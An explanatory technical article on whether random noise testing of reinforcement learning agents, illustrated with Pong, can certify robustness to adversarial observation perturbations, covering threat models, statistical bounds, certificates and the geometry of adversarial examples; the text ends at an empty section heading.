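# Whether randomized testing of reinforcement learning agents can certify robustness to adversarial inputs

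## What is being tested, and what would count as a certificate?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers usually judge the finished agent by running it many times, often with random noise on its inputs, and averaging the scores. An agent is adversarially robust if its score holds up when somebody who wants it to fail chooses the inputs, within stated limits. An agent can score well under random noise and still fail on chosen inputs, because most of these agents use neural networks, and a tiny, carefully chosen change to a network's input can completely alter its output. The question is whether good scores under random noise can ever prove that an agent will withstand chosen inputs.

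### One round of Pong

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) includes experiments on a simplified version of the Atari game Pong, which makes a convenient running example. At every time-step the agent receives an observation, a greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers between 0 and 1. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network that takes the last few frames as input and picks a move for the paddle. An episode is one complete run, which here ends as soon as either player scores, typically after about 100 steps. The return is the total reward in an episode, here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the expected return is the probability of winning.

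The game must include some randomness. In a fully predictable game, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly but trivially robust to false observations. Kumar and colleagues therefore made the agent's moves randomly "sticky".

Suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every frame, plays 10,000 rounds, and sees the agent win 9,800 of them. This is random testing, in which the tester draws perturbations independently from a fixed distribution and records the results.

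Write δ = (δ₁, …, δ_T) for the changes made to the frames of one episode, and J(π, δ) for the expected return of the policy π when its frames carry those changes. Let D be the test distribution and Δ the set of changes an adversary may make. Then:

Average-case value = **E** over δ drawn from D of J(π, δ)

Worst-case value = **min** over δ in Δ of J(π, δ)

The two lines differ only in the operator applied to J, which is an expectation in one and a minimum in the other. A minimum over a set can never exceed an average over the same set, but the minimum can be any distance below the average. One round of Pong has about 700,000 pixel values, so the lowest point of J may be far from all of the tester's 10,000 draws.

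### Threat models

The minimum is defined only once a threat model specifies Δ by stating what the adversary may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. In the threat model that matters most for noise tests, the adversary alters only the agent's observations. If it changes the pixels showing a ball on the agent's screen, the game continues from the ball's true position while the agent responds to a false one. The adversary need not be a person. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS, where an unlucky reading within the sensor's margin of error can send the car into a wall.

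Limiting the size of a change requires a way to measure it, and the literature mostly uses two. The l-infinity norm of a list of changes is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. In an image of four pixels, adding 0.1 to every pixel is a change with l-infinity norm 0.1 and l2 norm 0.2. Adding 0.2 to only one pixel is a change of 0.2 in both norms. Compared with a limit on the l2 norm, a limit on the l-infinity norm therefore leaves more room for faint changes spread over the whole picture and less for a strong change in one spot.

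Zhang and colleagues (2020) give their adversary a per-step budget ε in the l-infinity norm. On every step each pixel may move by up to ε, and any unused allowance lapses. For Atari games they set ε to 1/255, a single grey level, which was already enough for an attack to turn an undefended agent's 21–0 wins at full-length Pong into 0–21 defeats. Kumar and colleagues instead set a per-episode budget B in the l2 norm:

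√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

Here the adversary chooses how to divide the budget B across frames. It can make a change of length B/10 in each of 100 frames, or a change of length B/2 in each of only four.

A guarantee under one kind of budget does not automatically hold under the other. A shift of 1/255 in every pixel has an l2 length of about 0.33 in one frame and about 3.3 over 100 frames, so a guarantee for B = 1 does not cover an adversary who makes this shift throughout the round. But B = 1 allows an adversary to turn one pixel in one frame from black to white, which the per-step rule forbids.

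Other adversaries do not alter the agent's observations. One kind can choose the environment's starting conditions or physical parameters, such as the angle and speed of the serve in Pong. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches over environment parameters for a setting in which the agent breaks a safety rule. Another kind is an opponent acting in the environment. In Pong, the opponent can use legal moves to steer the ball into unusual positions, which the agent sees correctly. The average-case test in the example covers neither kind, since the tester varied only the pixels.

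### Why an episode is harder to defend than a single image

Research on adversarial inputs developed mainly around image classification, where the adversary alters one image and the classifier gives one answer. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks still concerns single calls to the network. An agent calls its network a hundred times in a round of Pong, and some calls matter more than others. A wrong move matters little while the ball is travelling away from the paddle, but it can lose the round when the ball is about to arrive. An adversary with a per-episode budget can wait for those few frames and use its whole budget on them, whereas random noise is spread evenly over all frames.

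An adversary may also be adaptive, choosing each perturbation after seeing the states, observations and actions so far. The minimum must then be taken over rules for choosing perturbations as well as fixed lists of them, which can lower the worst-case value but never raise it. Adaptivity also breaks some proofs borrowed from image classification. If an agent adds random noise to its observations as a defence, its actions leak information about that noise to the adversary. Kumar and colleagues use a two-step example to show that the standard guarantee for noise-protected classifiers then no longer applies directly.

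The consequences of each action for later states also matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, isolate this effect in a small grid world with traps and a target. Their agent uses no neural network and looks up its moves in a table that is optimal when observations are true. The adversary may report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The agent walks to the target without interference, but the best adversary makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. Smoothing a neural network would not fix this weakness, because it lies in the policy itself.

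### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to a next state s′, a reward R, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add a set B(s) of false states that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s, and call the result a state-adversarial MDP. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

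Their central result here is that, for a fixed policy, finding the best observation adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The proof is a construction. Treat the agent as part of the environment. Let the adversary's action be the choice of which state to show, and let the adversary's reward be the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Attach a penalty to any state outside B(s), large enough that the best adversary never picks one. This is an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy is the strongest attack on the original agent. The agent's value under that attack satisfies

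V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

By standard theory, a strongest adversary exists under the usual conditions and does not need to randomise. In a small finite problem, repeatedly applying the equation converges to the exact worst-case value.

The paper's appendix works through a problem with three states and two actions. In each state, exactly one action earns a reward of 1: action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always picks the rewarded action has value 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. If it shows the first state as the second, and the second and third as the first, the agent chooses wrongly every time and the value falls to 0. An agent that picks each action with probability 1/2 in every state has value 50, with or without an adversary.

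If a random test of the same problem replaced each observation with one of the three states, drawn uniformly, the clever policy would pick the rewarded action with probability 1/3 in the first state and 2/3 in the others. Its average value would therefore lie between 33 and 67. A tester could not tell from that range that the policy's worst case is 0, or that the coin-tossing policy is safer by 50 points.

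The same reduction works beyond plain observation attacks. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses it for an adversary who tries to increase a separate safety cost, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it for one who tampers with the agent's actions. If the adversary has a per-episode budget, its state must also include the remaining budget.

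Pong is far too large to solve exactly, because no computer can run through every possible frame. A practical alternative is to train a second neural network as the adversary, which requires running the agent but not seeing its internals. Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this and put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained adversary only approximates the best one. The agent's true worst-case score may be lower than any the trained adversary finds.

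### Four kinds of evidence

The 9,800 wins suggest an estimate of about 98% for the agent's win rate under this particular noise. If the noise always stayed within the adversary's budget, the average-case value would be an upper bound on the worst-case value, and the estimate would approximate that bound. But Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the bound is not guaranteed. An agent might do worse under heavy noise than under the best attack within a small budget.

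A statistical bound allows for luck in the sampled rounds. From 9,800 wins in 10,000 independent rounds, a standard calculation gives a true win rate of at least 97.5% under the same noise, with 95% confidence. This lower bound is proven, but it applies to average performance and doesn't bound the worst case. The term "formal verification" can mislead here, because Mazouni and colleagues use it both for methods that prove a property for every input in a region and for statistical model checking, which estimates by simulation how often an agent satisfies a property.

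An attack that searches for damaging perturbations within the threat model gives only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case performance. If the attack fails and the agent still wins, say, 95% of its rounds, the worst-case win rate is at most 95% (again up to sampling error), but it could be much lower. Kumar and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked their own noise-protected agents. The agents did much better than the proven guarantee required, and the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

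Only a certificate bounds the worst case from below. It is a proven floor under performance against every adversary in the threat model, either with certainty or with a stated statistical confidence. For a per-episode budget it has the form

min over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ B of J(π, δ) ≥ R̲

where R̲ is the guaranteed return and the minimum includes adaptive adversaries. The largest B for which the guarantee still holds is the certified radius.

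There is more than one way to establish such a floor. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved for one specially trained Pong agent that no allowed change could alter any action during the tested episodes, so the return could not change either. If the proof fails at even one step, this method may give no useful bound on the return, and they thought a certified return was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments are too complex. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the return directly, for agents that add random noise to their own observations. Their bounds hold with 95% confidence because they are based on sampled episodes.

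For the same agent and budget, a certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case performance and an attack gives an upper bound. If the Pong agent had a certified win rate of 60% and still won 90% of its games under the best known attack, its true worst-case win rate would be between 60% and 90%. For an agent that plays without added noise after the test, the 9,800 wins alone do not raise the lower bound above zero.

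## What does a set of random tests prove?

Suppose the Pong agent had won all 10,000 of its noisy rounds instead of 9,800. The tester could not conclude that it never loses under this noise, because an agent that loses one round in a million would usually win all 10,000 too. But an agent that loses one round in a hundred would almost certainly lose at least once, so winning every round does rule out high failure rates.

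### From a clean record to a failure rate

Let p be the true failure rate, the probability that the agent loses a single random round. If the rounds are independent, the probability of n wins in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

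Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean rounds it gives a failure rate below about 0.03%.

The 95% means that a tester who used this method repeatedly would state a false bound at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 0.03%, which also depends on how common good agents were to begin with.

The number of clean rounds needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. For a chance of error δ, the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), which is only 13.8 when δ is one in a million. But a bound on the failure rate that is ten times smaller takes ten times as many clean rounds, so plain sampling is a poor way to look for very rare failures.

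### When some rounds fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to a test with k failures. It is the failure rate p at which the tester would see k or fewer failures with probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n rounds fail. For 200 losses in 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the solution is p = 2.25%. The agent's win rate under this noise is therefore at least 97.75%, rounded down to 97.5% earlier.

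This bound holds for any number of rounds. The more familiar interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, relies on a normal approximation. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours Clopper-Pearson because intervals based on such approximations can contain the true value less often than they should. In the extreme case, when no failures are observed, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero, so the familiar interval would run from zero to zero.

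*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test around the Clopper-Pearson bound. The test is for buyers, such as telecom operators, who receive an agent as a sealed program and can only feed it observations and record its actions. An episode counts as a failure if the agent does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget, and an agent passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. One agent, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%. Even without added noise, only two of the twelve agents passed.

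For returns that are not simply wins and losses, a tester can use Hoeffding's inequality. If every return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ:

expected return ≥ sample average − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In the Pong example the last term is about 0.012, which gives a win rate of at least 96.8%. This is weaker than the Clopper-Pearson figure because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible returns. When the range is wide, the result can be almost useless. In one test by GS and colleagues, an agent's average reward was 26.45, but the guaranteed average was −273.54. The gap of 300 implies they allowed for a range of about 20,000 points. The guarantee is so low because it has to allow for rare, disastrous episodes that all 10,000 runs might have missed.

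This figure is a lower bound on the agent's average reward. A single episode can fall below it, although GS and colleagues at one point describe it as the minimum reward that the agent would receive.

### The worst of N draws

A tester could also look at the worst result instead of the average, which seems closer to what an adversary would achieve. The mathematics for this comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose physical parameters are known only within limits. Finding the exact worst case within those limits is often computationally intractable. In the 1990s Khargonekar and Tikku, and also Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, therefore worked out how many random draws would give a reliable substitute. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, extended their results. The condition is

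N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

With this many independent draws, the tester can be confident with probability 1 − δ that at most a fraction ε of the distribution gives a worse result than the worst one observed.

The proof starts with the worst fraction ε of all possible results. A single draw misses this region with probability 1 − ε, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which the condition keeps at or below δ. If at least one draw lands in the region, at most ε of the distribution can be worse than the worst draw. Ties between results, which are unavoidable when the only outcomes are a win and a loss, complicate the argument slightly, but Chen and Zhou show that the guarantee still holds.

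For ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the formula gives 13.816/0.01005, or 1,375 draws after rounding up. Suppose an agent plays 1,375 full-length games of Pong under random noise and its worst result is a 21–15 win. The tester can be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of games under the same noise would end with a worse score. For small ε, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, which is the rule of three rearranged.

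The formula does not include the number of pixels. Trying every combination of just two values per pixel in a single frame would take 2 to the power of 7,056 trials, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Random sampling avoids this because each run contributes only its result, a single number, however complicated the input was. The proof uses only the probability that a run's result lies beyond a given value.

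The proof bounds a fraction of cases, not the agent's minimum score, so it doesn't show where the remaining 1% of inputs lie or how badly the agent does on them. The agent might win those games by less or lose them 0–21, and an adversary can pick from that 1% every time.

### A failure that random tests will not find

A constructed example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the adversary can change each pixel by up to 1/255, or one grey level, at each step. The tester draws noise from within the same budget, moving each pixel up or down by exactly 1/255 with equal probability. Suppose also that the agent always wins unless 100 particular pixels all become brighter in the same frame, in which case it abandons the ball and loses the round.

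Random noise brightens all 100 pixels in a given frame with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. In 10,000 rounds of 100 frames each, the chance of seeing even one such frame is less than 1 in 10²⁴. The tester will almost certainly record 10,000 wins and report a failure rate below 0.03%, which is correct because the true rate under this noise is far lower.

An adversary who knows the pattern brightens those 100 pixels in the first frame and wins every round. The agent's average-case win rate is almost exactly 1 and its worst-case win rate is 0, even though the tester and the adversary could choose from the same set of perturbations. A billion more rounds would not change the result. The size of the failure regions in real trained networks is a separate, geometrical question.

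### What voids the statistical claim

Even the modest claim about average performance needs conditions that testers can easily break. The first is that the n episodes must be independent. Frames within an episode don't count separately, so 10,000 rounds of Pong give at most 10,000 tests, even if they contain a million frames. Testers can also overcount by reusing random seeds, which is harder to notice. If a simulator replays 100 distinct rounds 100 times each, the tester has 100 tests, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3% instead of 0.03%. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before every episode to keep episodes independent.

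The agent must also stay the same. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) states its version of the binomial bound for one fixed policy. If 100 agents each lose 0.05% of their rounds, each has about a 0.7% chance of winning 10,000 rounds in a row, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 49%. A developer who tests them all and keeps one with a clean record would claim a failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is 0.05%.

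Retraining an agent on its test failures creates a stronger form of the same bias and makes the required number of tests depend on dimension again. In *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (2017), the number of random samples required is the one given above if they only check a finished design. If a standard method uses them to fit the design, the number grows roughly in proportion to how many quantities are being adjusted, and with 100 of them it can be up to 70 times larger. A neural network can have millions of adjustable weights. Drawing a fresh test set after the last change to the agent avoids this problem.

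Testing under many conditions also requires a correction. GS and colleagues tested each agent under nine combinations of noise on its observations and actions. If nine independent bounds each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 61%. They therefore divided a total error probability of 10% among the nine combinations.

The last condition is that the test distribution matches the one the agent will meet. Another of the car-driving agents had no task failures in 10,000 noise-free episodes, which gave an upper bound of 0.04% on its failure rate, valid only under those test conditions. When GS and colleagues added Gaussian noise to its observations, at the lower of two strengths, it failed its task in 70% of episodes. Noise on its actions alone caused no task failures, even at the higher strength.

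An adversary is an extreme case of a changed distribution, because it can put all the probability on the most damaging perturbation. Running one attack many times does not show that an agent is robust to other attacks. GS and colleagues also report a certified operating region for one agent under "bounded adversarial" perturbations, but a bound estimated from sampled episodes covers only perturbations generated by the same procedure.

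### Robustness to most perturbations as a goal

Some researchers argue that the worst case is the wrong target to begin with. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose training image classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an image as a failure only if

P(the classifier is wrong under a random perturbation) > ρ

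They argue for the weaker standard because worst-case training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and for some classes of model the number of training examples it needs can be arbitrarily large. They believe a few rare perturbations cause most of these problems. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, a classifier can meet the weaker standard without losing any accuracy on ordinary inputs.

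The corresponding target for an agent is a return that it reaches under all but a fraction ρ of perturbations. The worst return in N random draws bounds this quantity, so random testing can certify it with a stated confidence. The claim must include that confidence because, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, no finite sample can verify with certainty that the share of harmful perturbations is below a limit. The full statement therefore contains two probabilities, such as 99.9999% confidence that at least 99% of perturbations are harmless.

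Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that accepting a small risk can be safer than insisting on a worst-case guarantee, because the guarantee holds only under the conditions the designer thought to include. They compare two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters, each following a Gaussian distribution. Controller A keeps the system stable everywhere inside a box that contains 91% of the probability, while controller B fails in 0.02% of the box. Over the whole distribution, A fails with probability 2.3% and B with probability about 0.02%, so A is 112 times as likely to fail. A fails as soon as one parameter passes a threshold just outside the box, where B usually still works. In a second example, the ratio of failure probabilities is 22,000.

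This is a good argument when nobody chooses the parameters. If an opponent could choose them within the box, B would fail every time and A would never fail. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006) states an assumption behind this kind of guarantee, that deviations are equally likely in every direction and small ones are more likely than large ones. The paper justifies this assumption by how engineers model and manufacture machines. An attacker will instead pick the most harmful direction. Part of the paper's warning still applies to attackers, since a real attacker may exceed the budget in the threat model, and neither a certificate nor random testing protects against that.

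Recent experiments on image classifiers show that a good score under random noise can be a poor guide to performance under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The noise columns cover images the model classifies correctly and give the average share of random perturbations that leave the classification unchanged. The attack column gives accuracy on all test images under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks.

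| Training method | Noise up to 0.03 per pixel | Noise up to 0.12 per pixel | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| With attacked images | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Under the weaker noise, the three classifiers' scores differ by only two percentage points, although one classifier resists nearly half the attacks and the others resist none. The stronger noise separates them much better, but the noise-trained classifier still scores 70.5% under that noise and 0% under attack.

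Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally gives robustness to random noise "for free", and tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Such methods may be more useful than this implies, because the paper's noise scores exclude images that a classifier gets wrong before any noise is added. On the stricter test of withstanding more than 99% of the weaker perturbations, the attack-trained classifier passes on 98.0% of the images it classifies correctly and the noise-trained one on 94.9%. But the attack-trained classifier classifies only 83.8% of all images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the noise-trained one. As a share of all images, the noise-trained classifier therefore passes on more, about 89% compared with 82%.

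The appropriate goal therefore depends on where the perturbations come from. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability in settings without an attacker, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. Probabilistic robustness suits a robot with a worn sensor, while worst-case robustness is needed if someone might alter the robot's camera feed to make it crash.

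Testers often do not know the distribution of perturbations even when there is no attacker. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for this situation. Allowing for more distributions can only lower the estimate. If it allows for every distribution within the perturbation budget, the most pessimistic one puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, so the estimate equals the worst-case value.

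## Why can an agent withstand random noise and fail under a much smaller chosen perturbation?

An agent can pass thousands of noise tests and then fail under a tiny attack, even without a strange trigger pattern. This can happen to a policy as simple as one that gives every pixel a weight and picks one of two actions based on the weighted sum.

### A policy with a flat boundary

Suppose the Pong agent looks at a single frame x and moves its paddle up if

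w·x + b > 0

and down otherwise. Here w is a list of fixed weights, one per pixel, w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels, and b is a constant. The frames for which the left-hand side is exactly zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The shortest path from x to this boundary runs parallel to w and has length

r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

An adversary who knows the weights can therefore change the action with a perturbation just longer than r, but not with a shorter one.

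Now suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the component of the noise along w can change the action. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the frame has, so

P(noise changes the action) = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, where d is the number of pixels, so larger frames have longer noise. Nearly all of that length lies in directions that make no difference to the policy.

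For one frame of 84 by 84 pixels, d is 7,056 and √d is 84. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes the action has length r = 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each pixel. The noise is then about 8.4 long, 17 times the length of that perturbation. But it changes the action only if its component in the perturbation's direction exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who tried 10,000 noisy copies of this frame would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no change in the action. If the weights are all the same size, the perturbation alters each pixel by one and a half grey levels out of 255, while the noise typically alters each by about 25.

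Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that this gap of about √d holds for linear classifiers. They also give an example of a rule that never makes a mistake even though its boundary is very close to the inputs. The task is to tell pictures of a vertical line from pictures of a horizontal one. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the vertical pictures and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. A linear rule cannot separate the two groups by the direction of the line, but it can classify every picture correctly by adding up the pixels. Changing each pixel by *a* then reverses its answer. An agent trained in a simulator could come to depend on a similarly faint cue without any effect on its score.

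### What kind of noise

The 3 in 10 million figure depends on the noise varying independently across pixels. If the weights are equal and the noise instead brightens or darkens the whole frame at once, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, all of the noise lies along w and changes the action 48% of the time.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to correlated noise of this sort and to noise drawn uniformly within a per-pixel limit. In the per-pixel case, the gap between random and chosen perturbations is roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. If a policy weights k pixels equally and ignores the rest, this ratio is √k, so the gap is 84 if the policy uses the whole frame but only 2 if it uses four pixels.

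Suppose a tester adds random noise of up to 1.5 times the smallest per-pixel change an adversary would need. With four pixels, the noise changes the action in 0.8% of draws, so a test of 10,000 draws would catch the failure. With 7,056 pixels, the noise's combined effect would have to land 97 standard deviations from its mean to change the action, so no practical test would catch it. Noise tests are therefore least informative about policies that combine weak evidence from many inputs.

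### Between random and chosen

An adversary might have only partial control. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied one who receives m randomly drawn directions and may combine them freely. For a linear classifier, the perturbation this adversary needs has a length of about

√(d/m) · r

When m = d, the adversary controls every direction and needs a perturbation of length only r. When m = 1, it can move only along one random line, and the typical length is on the order of √d · r, or 42 in the Pong example. When m = 70, or 1% of a frame's dimensions, the length is 10 times r, or 5. So an adversary that controls a random 1% of the directions can reliably change the action with a perturbation shorter than the noise, even though the noise itself almost never changes the action.

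Neural networks have curved boundaries, and here the proof needs a condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. They take the point on the boundary where this ball is smallest and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by its radius. The formula then holds up to constant factors if

κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m/d

or a somewhat stricter limit, depending on the confidence required. This is very demanding for m = 1. With r = 0.5 and one Pong frame, the ball would need a radius of at least 17,640, although the space of all possible frames is only 84 across from corner to corner.

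In experiments, the formula was much more accurate than the condition would suggest. For four image classifiers and values of m down to 1% of d, the average length needed was within 10% of √(d/m) · r. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also describes boundaries near real images as having low average curvature, which training on attacked images lowers further. Franceschi and colleagues relax the condition, requiring only that the boundary fit between two parallel planes near the point closest to the input. This allows the sharp creases found in many networks.

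### Reading a failure rate backwards

The linear formula also works in reverse. If a linear policy fails with probability μ under noise, the nearest failure lies at distance

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to argue that small successful attacks on image classifiers should surprise nobody, given how often the same classifiers fail under noise. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of about 0.23. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers, noise of that strength is about 5.5 long.

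The table applies the formula at σ = 0.1. The last column uses the rule of three, at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to nearest failure | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3 billion |

If a policy really were linear, a clean record would therefore put a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. After 10,000 clean tests on a frame, the tester could say with 95% confidence that no perturbation shorter than 0.34 changes the action there. Further testing would raise this bound slowly, since going from 300 clean tests to 3 billion would not triple it.

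Ford and colleagues checked the relation on real networks. For each image, they found the noise strength that gave a 1% error rate, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction. The prediction was least accurate for the classifier trained on attacked images, whose errors were further away than predicted.

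The predicted distance can also be far too large. Noise with σ = 0.08 made a classifier label one photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label got "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

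One part of the argument holds for any model, whatever the shape of its boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space has the smallest neighbourhood among all regions that noise hits with a given probability. So if a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image.

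Suppose an agent picks the wrong action only when the frame it sees is more than 8.56 away from the clean one. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length very close to 8.4 and exceeds 8.56 about 1% of the time. From that failure rate, the linear formula would predict that a perturbation of length 0.23 can make the agent fail on the clean frame, but no perturbation shorter than 8.56 does. In the opposite case, the agent picks wrong actions inside a ball of radius 0.05 whose center is 0.1 from the clean frame. An attack barely longer than 0.05 reaches this ball, but noise of length 8.4 never lands in it.

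Real networks seem to be closer to the linear case than to either of these, so a measurable failure rate under noise is good evidence that small attacks exist, but passing a noise test is only weak evidence that they don't. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences, which other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, also brought no improvement under Gaussian noise. A quick noise test would have raised doubts about them much sooner. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was an exception. Under strong noise, a classifier trained to resist small attacks was right on only 78.2% of images, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one, so a tester who ranked the two by noise would wrongly prefer the ordinary one.

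Some agents cannot withstand even random noise. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that small uniform noise significantly harmed the performance of Atari agents trained without noise, and suggests that these agents overfit because game frames lack the natural variation of photographs. An attack on such an agent may succeed merely because it disturbs the input. The paper's attack experiments therefore used only agents already trained with noise.

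### The paradox of apparent stability

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, gave this name to a combination of properties. The classifier is accurate, and large random perturbations hardly ever change its answers. Yet almost every input has a tiny perturbation that does, and an attacker can easily compute it. Their basic theorem takes an input at distance ε from a flat boundary and draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions. The noise then changes the answer with probability at most

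½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a Pong frame with ε = 0.5, random noise up to twice as long as the successful adversarial perturbation makes the agent fail less than once in 10⁴⁴⁰ draws. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 2 in 10¹⁶ at ten times the length and about 2 in a million at 17 times.

The probability that random noise causes a failure shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels only if the noise keeps the same total length as frames get larger. With a fixed amount of noise per pixel, the length grows with √n and the probability stays near Φ(−r/σ). Sutton and colleagues mention this caveat, but their warning that defences based on random noise may need exponentially many samples applies to noise of fixed total length. Certificates based on adding noise to the agent itself avoid this problem because they invert the formula for fixed per-pixel noise.

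Their experiments show the paradox in real networks, though in a milder form than in the theorem. They trained classifiers to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the attack, at least one succeeded for 0.17% of the images. That share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. If the decision boundary were flat and at the distance of the attack, the share would be at most 0.02% even at ten times the length. The true boundary may often have been closer, because the attack searched along only one direction per image, and curvature may also explain some of the difference. For ResNet50, which takes much larger inputs, 94% of ImageNet photographs were vulnerable, and random perturbations ten times as long as the attack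 succeeded for 2.5% of those.

Random noise can sometimes expose the weakness too. Sutton and colleagues constructed a problem with no gap between the two classes, in which typical inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, so random noise keeps changing a fixed share of the answers. A random test misses the weakness when the input lies a small but definite distance from the boundary, as is probably true of most frames for an agent that plays well under noise.

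### From one decision to a whole episode

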